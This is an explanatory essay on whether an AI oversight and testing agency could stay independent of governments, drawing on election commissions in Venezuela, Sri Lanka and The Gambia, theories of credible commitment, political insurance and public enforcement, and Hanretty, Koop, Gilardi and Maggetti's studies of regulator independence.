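# Can AI oversight institutions stay independent under governments that dislike scrutiny?

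## What independence means for an oversight body

An oversight body is a public institution that checks the conduct of a government or an industry and reports or acts on what it finds. Privacy regulators, election commissions and anti-corruption agencies are established examples. Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would create an agency that examines powerful AI models and reports its findings to the public or to other countries. Such an agency would depend on public money, and some of its findings would displease the government that funds it. Older oversight bodies have been in that position for decades, and their record is the nearest thing to evidence on how an AI agency would fare.

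Venezuela's July 2024 presidential election shows that a body can be independent in law without acting independently. The constitution makes the National Electoral Council an independent branch of government. Shortly after midnight on election night, the council declared the incumbent, Nicolás Maduro, the winner with 51.2% of the vote against 44.2% for Edmundo González. It published no results by polling station, blamed a cyberattack without offering evidence of one, and cancelled three audits that could have tested that explanation. The opposition had gathered more than 80% of the paper results forms that the voting machines printed, and these gave González 67.1% and Maduro 30.4%. The Carter Center, in *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025), reviewed the forms, found them accurate and concluded that the election was not democratic.

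In Sri Lanka's presidential election of January 2015, by contrast, the official in charge acted independently without having legal independence. The constitution provided for an Election Commission, but nobody had set one up, and a 2010 amendment let the president choose the heads of such commissions. A single Commissioner of Elections ran the vote from inside a government department. The incumbent, Mahinda Rajapaksa, had the help of state media, soldiers and public funds during the campaign. The commissioner intervened against the abuse of state media, election staff counted the votes in the open, and Rajapaksa narrowly lost. The Commonwealth Observer Group's *Sri Lanka Presidential Election 2015 Interim Statement* (2015) said that the commissioner's office "lacks legislative independence from the Executive" but called the commissioner's integrity deeply impressive. The group's *Sri Lanka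 Parliamentary Elections*, on the vote held that August, reported that power had passed quickly and peacefully after Rajapaksa's defeat.

Neither Commonwealth account describes an order to falsify the Sri Lankan count, so it is hard to know how much pressure the commissioner withstood. The Gambia is a harder test. Its constitution guaranteed the election commission's independence, but the president appointed all five members. The Commonwealth's *Legal and Constitutional Framework for Elections* records that between 1996 and 2011 three chairs lost their posts, one of them twice, as did three other members, apparently without due process. In December 2016 the commission announced that President Yahya Jammeh, in power for 22 years, had lost. Jammeh accepted the result and then rejected it, but the commission defended its figures despite pressure from the authorities. The EU Election Observation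 Mission's *The Gambia National Assembly Elections* attributes the broad public confidence the commission later enjoyed to this defence. The commission acted independently even though the constitutional guarantee had not protected earlier commissioners.

### Legal and actual independence

Political scientists distinguish an oversight body's legal independence from its independence in practice. Legal independence, also called formal or de jure independence, is the protection from political direction written into the body's founding law. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) assesses it by checking the statute for who appoints the head and for how long, whether the term is renewable, who can dismiss the head, where the budget comes from, who controls staffing and who can overturn a decision. Each provision can block a particular form of pressure. A non-renewable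 term, for instance, prevents a government from offering reappointment as a reward for compliance.

Actual independence, or de facto independence, is how far a body's daily decisions are free of political direction. Under the definition Hanretty and Koop give in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, a body lacks full political independence if politicians interfere with it or if it takes their preferences into account unprompted. An official who drops an inquiry because the minister would dislike it has followed no instruction, and an outsider will probably find no trace of the decision. This makes actual independence much harder to observe than legal independence.

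Gilardi and Maggetti say an independent body must form its own view and be able to act on it without outside restriction. Electoral commissioners can meet the first condition but not the second. *Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence* (Cheeseman and Elklit, 2020) mentions political leaders who refuse to comply with a commission's decisions, and seconded staff, sometimes military, who take decisions away from the commissioners.

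An oversight body can be captured by the government it should check, through law, appointments, money or fear, or by the companies it should check. The economist George Stigler made this second danger, industry capture, central to the study of regulation in 1971. Gilardi and Maggetti assess the two relationships separately, since an agency can be independent of ministers but still close to the firms it regulates. Political and industry pressure may also favor the same decisions. If a government wants its national AI companies to succeed, a regulator that pleases the companies also pleases the government, and an outsider will struggle to tell which has captured it.

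The best-known legal shield is removal protection, a rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated causes, but it works only as far as courts enforce it. In US law the usual causes are "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This rule protected the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition regulator, until the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, President Trump had by then dismissed dozens of officials with this kind of protection, but the Court upheld it for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

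### Independence, competence and accountability

Independence is a matter of degree, since every agency depends on its surroundings to some extent. Gilardi and Maggetti place agencies on a continuum from full autonomy to full dependence. Independence also changes over time. Cheeseman and Elklit grade election commissions as highly, moderately or not independent, and advise reassessing them at every election because informal relations between a ruling party and a commission can shift quickly.

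Independence is also different from power. An agency "may possess limited powers but exercise them independently", as Hanretty and Koop put it, or hold wide powers and use them as instructed. Sri Lanka's election commissioner acted independently but lacked the means to enforce election law, and the abuse of state resources continued through the campaign.

Independence also does not guarantee good work. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had more than 2,500 staff, important powers and, in Gilardi and Maggetti's judgement, independence both on paper and in practice. It still drew public blame for light-touch regulation and for failing to prevent the financial crisis. Venezuela's electoral council lacked independence, but the Carter Center credited it with extensive technical expertise, from fingerprint identification to voting machines with robust audits. Its refusal to publish the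 results was so damning partly because those machines had produced a reliable record.

An agency that must answer for its decisions afterwards can still be independent, although many people assume that more accountability means less independence. It is dependent if it takes instructions before it decides. Most independent election commissions report to a permanent committee of the legislature, according to Joseph's *Independence in Electoral Management* (2021). When Hanretty and Koop surveyed 175 regulators around the world, those with heavier duties to report to the legislature tended to have more legal independence. Joseph also warns against equating independence with impartiality. A commission free of the government's control could still favour the opposition.

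### Three kinds of agency for comparison

A data protection authority enforces privacy law against companies and the state. It hears complaints, investigates, orders organisations to stop using data or to delete it, and in many countries imposes fines. It usually comments on draft laws too. Governments hold some of the largest collections of personal data, in tax offices, hospitals, police forces and border agencies, so an authority that does its job will eventually have to tell a ministry that a database or a surveillance programme is unlawful. By then a minister may have announced the project and spent the money. This agency resembles an AI regulator more than the other two kinds do, because it supervises an industry and the state with the same staff and has to understand the technology of both.

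An election commission runs or supervises elections. It may register voters and parties, draw constituency boundaries, organise the polling, count the votes and announce the winner. Some commissions also police campaign money. Joseph describes how South Korea's can demand financial documents, summon party representatives for questioning and issue fines. About 63% of the world's election bodies are formally independent of the executive, 23% are part of it and 13% mix the two models, according to figures Cheeseman and Elklit take from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy. A commission can embarrass a government more than other oversight bodies can, because it may have to announce that the government has lost office. Everyone knows in advance when the election will be held and which result the government wants.

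An anti-corruption agency is a specialised public body that investigates, prosecutes or prevents corruption. Some agencies bring their own cases to court, while others hand their evidence to the public prosecutor. Preventive work includes checking officials' asset declarations and reviewing the rules for public contracts. People who award contracts, licences and jobs have the best opportunities for corruption, so a serious investigation tends to lead towards ministers and the people who finance their parties. Unlike an election commission, which threatens the government as a whole on a known date, an anti-corruption agency threatens particular people with prison at any time, and some of them may vote on its budget.

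### How governments weaken oversight bodies

Governments have many ways to weaken a body that troubles them, and some require no change in the law.

- Abolition: in 2010 Britain planned to break up the FSA and divide its work among new and old agencies, though in response to regulatory failure and not to unwelcome findings (Gilardi and Maggetti).
- Rewriting the mandate: amendments of 2001 took the drawing of constituency boundaries away from The Gambia's election commission and gave it to a new commission that still did not exist ten years later (the Commonwealth).
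- Choosing the head: after Venezuela's electoral council resigned in 2023 with five years of its term left, the presidency of the new council went to the country's former comptroller general, its most disputed appointment (the Carter Center).
- Dismissal: President Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without cause in March 2025, as told in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).
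- Leaving posts vacant: Sri Lanka revived the council that nominates election commissioners in April 2015, but it met once before the August election and no commissioner took office (the Commonwealth Observer Group).
- Cutting money: The Gambia's commission did not control its own budget, so the government could squeeze it without touching the constitution (the EU Election Observation Mission).
- Moving the body under a ministry: the Czech Republic went back from an independent election body to a government-run one in 1995 (Joseph).
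- Withholding information: Venezuela's council signed an agreement that promised the Carter Center's observers free access, then denied them the detailed results (the Carter Center).
- Stopping publication: a Canadian law of 2014 restricted the chief electoral officer's freedom to speak publicly on anything beyond voting procedures (Joseph).
- Prosecuting staff: a Guatemalan court convicted Virginia Laparra, an anti-corruption prosecutor, of abuse of authority in 2022.

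These methods differ in how hard they are for a government to use and how much notice they attract. Abolition normally needs a public vote in the legislature, while a government can leave seats vacant just by delaying appointments. Open demotion seems to be rare, at least for election bodies. Joseph counts 17 changes of institutional model worldwide between 2006 and 2021, and the recent ones all moved towards the independent model. But that count would miss what happened in Venezuela in 2023, when the electoral council kept its constitutional rank but lost its members.

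### What an AI oversight body would do

An AI oversight body could test models, demand information from developers, publish findings, block a release and inspect data centres. Governments would resent some of these powers more than others.

Testing means running trials on a model to learn what it can do, for example whether it helps a novice build a weapon or evades the controls placed on it. A government would often welcome this work because it wants the answers itself, but it would be less welcoming if a ministry or an army were already using the model. Similarly, when an oversight body demands information from a private developer, the developer objects, but the state has its own reasons to refuse when the demand concerns a classified contract or goes to a government department.

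Governments most predictably resent an oversight body when it publishes its findings. A warning that a minister welcomes in private can do damage in print, because it may show that officials approved a system against advice, or that a favoured national company takes less care than its foreign rivals. Some findings would also help attackers, so a government sometimes has a good reason to keep them secret. It can also use that risk as an excuse, and outsiders who cannot see the findings cannot tell whether the secrecy is justified.

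A power to block a release would bring the body into conflict with economic policy. A delay does immediate and identifiable harm, such as lost investment or a lost lead over another country, while its benefit is an accident that never happens. That harm would matter most to a government that believes it is in a race.

Inspecting data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, might cause little friction while private firms own them and the questions concern safety. Under an international agreement that limits AI development, inspectors might have to report that the government itself was breaking the agreement, perhaps at a military site. They would then be in a similar position to an election commission announcing that the incumbent has lost, but the government would also control their access to the site.

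## Theories of why governments leave oversight bodies alone

Most governments could weaken a body that reports unwelcome findings, but many such bodies last for decades. Political scientists have offered four main explanations. A government may need to reassure investors or foreign partners, it may expect to be in opposition one day, it may fear the voters, or the body may have allies who will defend it. Much of this theory concerns courts, which, like oversight bodies, control neither money nor police and rely on governments to comply with their decisions.

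### Credible commitment

A government can attract private investment in a telephone network by giving the power over prices to an agency it does not control. Without such an agency, a minister seeking votes could force down a company's prices after it has laid cables that it cannot move. Investors foresee this and stay away. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, Majone (1996) argued that democracies need such "non-majoritarian institutions", meaning public bodies outside the direct control of voters and ministers.

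The promise is worth little if the government can easily take it back. North and Weingast made this point in an article on seventeenth-century England. As PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarises their argument, a rule that a ruler can readily revise affects the economy differently from the same rule when the ruler cannot revise it.

If the theory is right, regulators should have the most legal independence where governments most need private investors. Gilardi and Maggetti report roughly this pattern in Europe, where energy and telecoms regulators have more legal independence than regulators of food safety, medicines and the environment. But governments also set up independent regulators in fields with few investors to reassure. Gilardi and Maggetti attribute this largely to imitation, since independent agencies had become the normal way to regulate. In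 their view, the need for credibility is a better explanation of how independent an agency is than of why it exists.

The theory is less able to explain why governments tolerate anti-corruption agencies, since these threaten ministers personally. The conference paper *Effective Anti-Corruption Agencies and Foreign Direct Investment* proposes that a government may still tolerate an effective agency if it is keen enough to attract foreign investors. The theory would be weakened if governments that depend on outside money attacked such agencies as often as other governments do, or if investors did not react to the attacks.

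### Political insurance

In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, Ginsburg (2002) considers politicians who write a constitution before they know who will win the next election. A strong court will restrain them if they win and protect them if they lose. They will want one if the probability of losing, multiplied by the harm they expect to suffer if they lose, is greater than the harm of having judges who may rule against them.

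Ginsburg uses France to illustrate both sides of this calculation. Charles de Gaulle was confident of winning elections, and the constitutional council created at his urging could review a law only before it took effect and only if certain state bodies asked. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party governed in a coalition and could expect to lose power, let minorities in parliament request reviews too.

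The commitment and insurance theories lead to opposite predictions about dominant parties. Under the commitment theory, a court exists to reassure the weaker parties, so a very large party should have to accept a stronger court because the others have more to fear from it. The insurance theory predicts that a very large party will want a weaker court because it expects to govern. Ginsburg compared eighteen countries and found independent and powerful courts where politics was divided or deadlocked, which favours the insurance theory. But the sample is small, and it concerns how politicians designed courts, not how they treated them later.

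An oversight body also works as insurance only if it can protect a party after that party loses power. Ginsburg points out that a party in opposition gains nothing from a court whose judges the president alone has chosen. The same would be true of The Gambia's election commission, whose members the president appointed. A body created by ordinary statute is also weak insurance, because the next majority can repeal the statute. Ginsburg's answer is that constitutions are hard to amend, which helps an election commission with constitutional status, but most regulators have only a statute.

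Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, suggests that protection for an independent court might last because parties that alternate in power can use the court to enforce mutual restraint. Each holds back because it will need the court again. The model requires real political competition, moderate rulings, and parties that dislike risk and think ahead. The need for moderation is awkward for an oversight body, because if its findings are very damaging, even a party that expects to lose power may prefer to get rid of it.

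The chapter *Judges and Politicians* argues that political competition can even make courts less independent in countries that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, because a weak incumbent there needs obedient courts more than a strong one does. The insurance theory would therefore be in doubt if, even in established democracies, governments facing likely defeat attacked oversight bodies more often than secure ones did.

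### Public enforcement

The third explanation relies on voters. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of officials as a coordination problem. Citizens can restrain a government if enough of them act together, but each may hesitate without knowing whether the others will act. An abuse that hurts one group may also benefit another. Limits on government last only when officials find it in their interest to respect them. A clear rule, such as removal protection, could help citizens coordinate because everyone can recognise the same breach.

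A government can evade an unwelcome decision when the public agrees with the evasion or does not notice it. *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (Vanberg, 2004) describes an example of each. In 1995 Germany's constitutional court struck down a Bavarian rule that put a crucifix in every state elementary classroom. More than 700,000 people signed against the ruling, and Bavaria's parliament passed a new rule that still required the crosses but provided for a compromise if parents objected. In 1992 the court struck down a fixed payment to political parties, and two years later parliament introduced a bonus on each party's first five million votes, which had much the same effect. Some politicians and lawyers objected, but the public paid little attention.

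Vanberg concludes that public opinion, the transparency of the political environment and the interests of the governing majority strongly influence judges' decisions. If an oversight body softens its findings for the same reasons, the government has no cause to attack it, so the absence of attacks does not prove that voters are protecting it.

*The Costs of Court Curbing* (Driscoll and Nelson, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,000 Americans on how much voters would punish a politician for attacking a court. Each respondent read about a senator who supported a plan to stop the Supreme Court from hearing cases on controversial issues, opposed the plan, or only praised the Court. When the senator's party was not stated, respondents' support for the senator, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.14 lower if the senator backed the plan than if the senator opposed it. But the two-thirds of respondents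 with low or middling regard for the Court imposed no detectable penalty in that comparison.

Party loyalty also weakened the punishment. When respondents divided an imaginary $1,000 of campaign donations, they gave a senator of their own party $104 less for supporting the plan than for opposing it. Only $29 of that went to the senator's opponent, and the rest to a different race. The experiment was probably a favourable test of the theory, since the US Supreme Court was among the most respected courts in the world and is far better known than any regulator. Engst and Gschwend found a similar limit in a survey experiment across several countries. People generally preferred neutral court reforms to ones that favoured their own side, but this preference was weaker where politics was polarised or trust in courts was low.

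Publicity can hurt an unpopular body. Krehbiel argues that a government can gain votes by defying a court that voters dislike if they are paying attention. A government may also be able to weaken a body's public standing before openly moving against it. Driscoll and Krehbiel (2025), in *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, hold that courts can check executives as long as the public sees the courts as independent, which a few partisan appointments could put in doubt. More encouragingly, *Awareness of Executive Interference and the Demand for Judicial Independence* found that well-informed citizens in countries with frequent interference notice it and still want independent courts, even if they trust the existing ones less.

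If a government openly attacked a popular oversight body and lost no support, that would be the clearest evidence against the public enforcement theory. Ukraine's government backed down over its anti-corruption agencies after protests in July 2025, which fits the theory. But foreign donors were also pressing it to back down, so credible commitment could also explain the retreat.

### Reputation

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) gives agencies a more active role than the accounts above. It studies US agencies between 1862 and 1928 whose officials won the freedom to act independently. According to Legal Planet's summary, *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012), middle-ranking officials, mostly bureau chiefs, were behind parcel post, national forest conservation and the Food and Drug Act, and they often succeeded despite an indifferent or hostile Congress. They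 first earned a reputation for effectiveness, then used it to build networks of supporters as varied as farmers, academics and businesses. American Affairs adds that such agencies recruited outstanding staff and worked across the country, where the public could see the results.

A later article by Carpenter and colleagues defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by many audiences. The variety of audiences matters because a government can dismiss a complaint from one interest group more easily than the same complaint from business, universities and its own supporters.

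It is less clear that a good reputation and connections protect an oversight body. Farmers who received parcels knew the Post Office was useful, but people who benefit from an honest audit seldom know that they have, and the audit's findings make enemies. Causation could also run the other way, since an agency that politicians leave alone has more time to earn a good reputation. The theory would be wrong if governments dismantled respected, well-connected agencies as readily as obscure ones with similar powers and similarly damaging findings.

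### Agencies created for show

Some governments create oversight bodies without ever intending to be scrutinised. *Anticorruption Agencies in Democracies* (Chrun, 2019) describes rulers who respond to public anger over corruption by creating an agency for show and setting it up to fail by giving it weak powers. Such an agency may survive for years because it threatens nobody, so its survival is not evidence that it is independent.

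An oversight body created for show can become effective. Chrun finds that international organisations with political or economic leverage can push a government to give an agency the power to punish. An agency's own officials may also make it effective. Gilardi and Maggetti cite research on competition agencies that gradually redefined their role and came to affect markets, although politicians had designed them partly as symbols and did not expect them to be active.

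### Combining the theories

A simple inequality, offered only as an illustration, puts these ideas together. A government refrains from attacking a body when

S < P × D + Q × V

S is how much scrutiny hurts the government. P is the chance that somebody notices an attack on the oversight body and punishes it, and D is how much the punishment hurts. Q is the chance that the governing party will lose office, and V is what the body would be worth to that party in opposition.

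A government has reason to leave an oversight body alone when it would lose more by interfering than it would gain by escaping scrutiny. In the public enforcement theory, the deterrent is the likelihood and severity of public punishment. Credible commitment mostly increases the severity, because investors and foreign partners can punish the government too. A good reputation increases both, because it gives the body allies who watch for interference and object to it. In the insurance theory, a government that may lose office keeps the body independent so that it can scrutinize the next government. A window-dressing body scrutinizes so little that the government can leave it alone even if interfering would bring little punishment and the body would be of little use to it out of office.

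With invented values of S = 10, P = 0.3, D = 20, Q = 0.5 and V = 12, the right side is 6 + 6 = 12, which is more than 10, so the body is safe. If the opposition collapses and Q falls to 0.1, the right side drops to 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 and the government attacks, although neither the body nor the public has changed. P would then have to rise above 0.44 to save the body.

P also depends on how a government attacks the body. It is likely to be high for abolition and low for leaving seats vacant, so a body can be safe from abolition and still lose its members.

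In practice, the quantities in the formula can affect one another. An attack that angers voters both brings punishment and raises Q. *Judges and Politicians* argues that weak incumbents have a greater need for obedient courts. If the same is true of other institutions, S rises along with Q, and in the first example an S of 14 would be enough to cause an attack. V can also be negative for ministers who expect an anti-corruption agency to prosecute them once they leave office.

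### Predictions for a body that tests AI models

Secrecy is the most obvious difference between a body that tests AI models and an election commission. Voters would notice a missing election result, but not a missing confidential report that they never knew existed. In the example, if secrecy cuts P from 0.3 to 0.1, the right side falls from 12 to 8 and the government attacks, despite a 50% chance of losing office. The public enforcement theory therefore implies that governments will interfere most with unpublished work, and that a body will be safer if it announces in advance when it will report. By Krehbiel's argument, though, the announcement helps only if the public supports the body.

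The theory of credible commitment suggests that a government would leave alone a testing body whose results matter to outsiders. If other countries accepted the body's tests in place of their own, the government's own AI companies could lose foreign sales if it tampered with them. Tests of military systems would get no such protection. Investors may not help much either. Telephone companies' investors wanted a regulator that ministers could not pressure, but AI developers' investors may welcome a weaker testing body. In this respect AI testing looks more like food safety than telecoms, so the theory would predict fairly modest legal independence.

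Under the insurance theory, an oversight body's value to a party depends on what the body tests. An opposition party gains little from learning that a commercial chatbot is safe, and much more from a body that can find out whether ministries are using AI to watch opponents or sway voters, but investigating ministries also has a much higher S. Parties should be most willing to protect this work when an election is close and neither side knows who will control the systems afterwards. Strong protection under a party with no serious rival would be evidence against the theory.

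A new testing body has no reputation yet, so Carpenter's argument implies that its early years are the most dangerous. Its first allies would probably be other government departments, foreign testing bodies, researchers and the developers themselves. Some of them would know about confidential work and could object when ministers interfered with it, which would partly offset the fall in P. But relying on developers risks industry capture, and they may withdraw their support the first time a finding delays a product.

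Comparing testing bodies that publish little with those that publish a lot is therefore one way to tell two of the theories apart. If those that publish little are just as safe from interference, voters are probably not protecting them, and well-informed allies become a better explanation. The comparison would have to exclude bodies that are safe only because they never find anything unwelcome.

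## Statistical studies of regulators' legal and actual independence

To test whether legal protection stops politicians from interfering with agencies, researchers have measured both the law and politicians' behaviour across many agencies, mainly West European regulators of competition, finance, energy, telecoms, medicines, food and the environment. Agencies with stronger legal protection seem to act more independently on average, once researchers allow for other differences between countries. But the effect is modest, and many agencies do not fit the pattern.

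### Scoring the law

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored the legal independence of 106 regulators in 17 countries from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Officials answered a questionnaire about their agency's statute, which covered five subjects: the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each answer has a fixed score, and each subject counts for a fifth of the total. The highest score was 0.83, and about 20% of the cases scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself.

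An invented agency shows how the scoring works. Its statute has these provisions on the head:

| Provision | Invented statute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Term of office | 5 years | 0.60 |
| Who appoints the head | One minister | 0.00 |
| Dismissal | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 |
| Other government posts | Forbidden | 1.00 |
| Reappointment | Allowed once | 0.50 |
| Independence a requirement for the job | No | 0.00 |

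The six scores average 0.46. Suppose the board serves on the same terms and also scores 0.46. The statute declares the agency independent, allows only courts to overturn its decisions, and requires it to send annual reports to government and parliament for information only, which gives 0.84. The government funds the agency and controls its budget, but the agency decides its own structure and has a say in staffing, which gives 0.38. The agency shares its regulatory powers with the government, which gives 0.25. The five scores average 0.48, a little above the mean of 0.41 in Gilardi's sample.

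If parliament lets the minister dismiss the agency's head and board at will, the total score falls only from 0.48 to 0.43. If parliament instead gives the agency sole charge of regulation, the score rises from 0.48 to 0.63. Gaining powers therefore changes the score more than three times as much as losing removal protection.

Hanretty and Koop object to this mixing of power with independence, and to several other assumptions behind such indices. Researchers choose the weights themselves. They usually score appointment by parliament as more independent than appointment by ministers, although the same party often controls both. They may also treat a statute's silence as weak protection when the drafters left out a rule because they thought it unnecessary, for instance because they assumed nobody in government would also try to sit on the board.

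Their alternative borrows a method from educational testing. An examiner cannot observe a pupil's ability directly but can infer it from the answers to many questions, and can also find out which questions separate strong pupils from weak ones. In Hanretty and Koop's model, the agencies are the pupils and the legal provisions are the questions:

x = α + βθ + ε

θ is an agency's legal independence, and x is its tendency to have a protective version of a given provision. α reflects how common that protection is among agencies generally, β how closely the provision tracks legal independence, and ε is chance. Hanretty and Koop estimated these quantities from their survey of 175 agencies.

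Hanretty and Koop dropped four items whose β was close to zero or negative: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, whether the agency has exclusive authority in its field, and how much it must report to the legislature. The result on appointments was the most surprising, since every index they knew of included them. They suggest that the method of appointment may still affect actual independence even though it is unrelated to the rest of the statute.

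*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) lists β, a measure of how well each provision predicts the rest of the statute, for the remaining items. The value is 1.52 for a ban on the head holding other public posts, 1.06 for the rule on reappointing the head, 0.58 for the rule on dismissing the head and only 0.13 for the source of the agency's funding. β does not measure which protections a new agency needs most. A secure source of money could be very valuable to an agency and still have a low β, if legislators grant it to well-protected and poorly protected agencies alike.

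The survey relied on agencies to describe their own statutes, but when Hanretty and Koop read the statutes of twenty European competition authorities, they found that the replies were mostly accurate. Agencies in richer countries were also more likely to reply, so the results may not apply to developing countries.

The scoring method can change a study's conclusions. Gilardi tested a version of the insurance theory and found that regulators had more legal independence in countries where governments were more likely to lose office to rivals with different preferences. Legal independence was lower where parties alternated very quickly, apparently because a defeated party could expect to return soon and would then be constrained by the agency itself. When Hanretty and Koop rescored the same regulators with their own model, they no longer found this drop. They still found that legal independence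 increased with the risk of losing office, which supports the insurance theory as an account of how governments design agencies.

### Inferring actual independence from departures

Ministers seldom leave a record of the pressure they put on a regulator, so researchers look at when the heads of agencies leave. Alex Cukierman and colleagues developed two measures of this kind for central banks in the 1990s:

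Turnover rate = changes of head ÷ years observed

Vulnerability = changes of government soon followed by a change of head ÷ all changes of government

Hanretty and Koop applied both measures to regulators. They defined "soon" as within six months, and counted any election, new prime minister or new combination of governing parties as a change of government. They calculated turnover as one divided by the average tenure of an agency's heads, which gives nearly the same result over a long period.

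Suppose an agency changes its head four times in 20 years. Its turnover rate is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20, or an average of one new head every five years. The government changes five times in the same period, and a new head takes over within six months after two of those changes, so the agency's vulnerability is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40. The average regulator in Hanretty and Koop's sample had a turnover rate of 0.19 and a vulnerability of 0.09. This agency's heads serve about as long as the average regulator's, but they are far more likely to be replaced soon after a change of government.

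To combine the two measures, Hanretty and Koop calculated how many standard deviations an agency was above average on each, averaged the two figures and subtracted the result from one. The invented agency is 0.08 standard deviations above average on turnover and 2.2 above on vulnerability. The mean is about 1.15, so its actual independence score is 1 − 1.15 = −0.15. The average agency scores 1, and the lowest in the sample scored −2.03.

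Some of the departures in the data were clearly political. After a new government took office in Greece following the March 2004 election, every board member of the financial markets regulator lost their post. In Portugal, Abel Mateus, the chair of the competition authority, quarrelled with ministers over antitrust measures against former state utilities, and the government later declined to reappoint him. Hanretty and Koop found few clear dismissals. Heads more often resigned first, and most often the government let their terms run out, which a rule on dismissal does not prevent.

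Turnover also counts agency heads who retire or leave for a better job. Still, Hanretty and Koop's combined measure reflects more than noise. It correlated at 0.67 with the share of heads who left before completing two-thirds of their term, which Maggetti had calculated separately.

### The average effect of legal protection

Hanretty and Koop collected the dates that 321 heads of 87 agencies in 17 West European countries held office. They used a regression to estimate how actual independence varied with legal independence, allowing for the rule of law in each country and the number of "veto players", which are actors, such as coalition partners, whose agreement a government needs before it can act.

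An increase of one standard deviation in legal independence (0.22 on its 0-to-1 scale) was associated with an increase of about 0.2 in actual independence, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The association with the rule of law was about twice as large. A difference of one standard deviation in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, was associated with an increase of around 0.5 in actual independence. Agencies were also more independent where there were more veto players.

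Hanretty and Koop illustrate the size of these effects with the Greek financial regulator. To become as independent in practice as its German counterpart, BaFin, it would need the third-highest level of legal independence in the sample, and Greece would also have to become as law-abiding as Norway. Nobody knows a quick way to improve the rule of law, but a legislature can pass the new statute in a year.

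The raw correlation between legal and actual independence was only 0.03, so a simple comparison of agencies would have missed the effect. Veto players are a plausible explanation. Gilardi found that countries with many veto players tend to give their regulators less legal independence, perhaps because policy there is already hard to change. If veto players also protect agencies in practice, agencies with weak statutes will often be safe anyway, which hides any benefit of a strong statute. German regulators have some of the weakest statutes in Western Europe, yet BaFin has a good record of independence.

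The result is not very robust, though. Legal independence was more clearly linked to vulnerability than to turnover, and the link to turnover was significant only at the 10% level. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the estimates for legal independence narrowly missed significance even at that level. The study also compares different agencies rather than following the same agency before and after a reform. Governments that intend to respect an agency may be more willing to give it a strong statute, so the link may reflect those intentions rather than an effect of the statute.

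*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* compares competition authorities in 30 countries between 2005 and 2014, using ratings of their work rather than departures. A specialist publisher based the ratings largely on expert opinion. Authorities with more legal independence did better work, but more formal accountability to politicians did not improve it. This is only indirect evidence about actual independence, because an authority can do good work and still avoid offending ministers, but it does suggest that the statutes have some practical effect.

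### Agencies that do not match their statutes

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, studied 16 West European regulators in more depth. The evidence on independence from politicians went well beyond the departure of agency heads. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, it covered contacts between politicians and the agency, movement of people between the two, party influence on appointments, and political influence over the budget, internal organisation and regulation itself.

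Maggetti found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The study used fuzzy-set analysis, a method for finding which conditions, alone or together, go with an outcome. Each agency gets a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs to a category such as "legally independent" or "independent in practice". Legal independence would be necessary if no agency scored higher for independence in practice than for legal independence, and sufficient if none scored lower.

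There were clear exceptions. BaFin and the Swedish competition authority were more independent in practice than their statutes suggested, while the Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so. Sweden had one of each, so national culture cannot be the whole explanation. Maggetti concluded that an agency's age, the number of veto players and membership of European networks of regulators decisively influenced actual independence. Older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians. The networks mainly helped regulators stay independent of industry, by giving them expertise and allies when dealing with companies.

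### Whether the two findings conflict

Law can matter without being sufficient for independence, because it can improve the average without working in every case. Suppose that 60% of agencies with strong statutes act independently, compared with 40% of those with weak statutes. A strong statute then raises an agency's chance of acting independently by half. But it is not sufficient, since 40% of agencies with strong statutes still fail to act independently, and it is not necessary, since 40% of those with weak statutes succeed.

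Maggetti's sample of 16 agencies is too small to show that the law made no difference on average, so it does not establish a real conflict. When Gilardi and Maggetti fitted a line through the 16 cases, actual independence rose by 0.37 for each point of legal independence, with a standard error of 0.43. The range within two standard errors of that estimate is about −0.5 to 1.2, so the data cannot rule out either zero, which would mean the law had no effect, or one, which would mean it translated fully into practice.

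In Maggetti's study, having several veto players was associated with high actual independence when the agency also had high legal independence. One explanation is that under a strong statute, a government must take a formal step, such as amending the law, before it can control the agency, and veto players can block that step. If one party controls both the cabinet and parliament, the same statute delays the government only until it passes an amendment. This is still a hypothesis, because Hanretty and Koop estimated separate effects for legal independence and veto players and did not test whether each strengthens the other.

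### Heads who obey

The most serious weakness of measures based on departures is that they make an obedient agency look independent. A head who does whatever the minister wants has no reason to resign and gives the minister no reason to look for a replacement, so turnover and vulnerability will both be low.

Hanretty and Koop tried to address the possibility that heads keep their posts by being obedient. They looked at the 26 heads who had served for twelve years or more. Of these, 18 led agencies where no change of government had been quickly followed by a change of head. The careers of the other eight did not suggest obedience. Gordon Borrie, for example, ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, mostly under Conservative governments, and later joined the House of Lords as a Labour member. The check is reassuring about very long-serving heads, but it does not rule out obedience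 among heads who serve an ordinary five-year term and leave on time.

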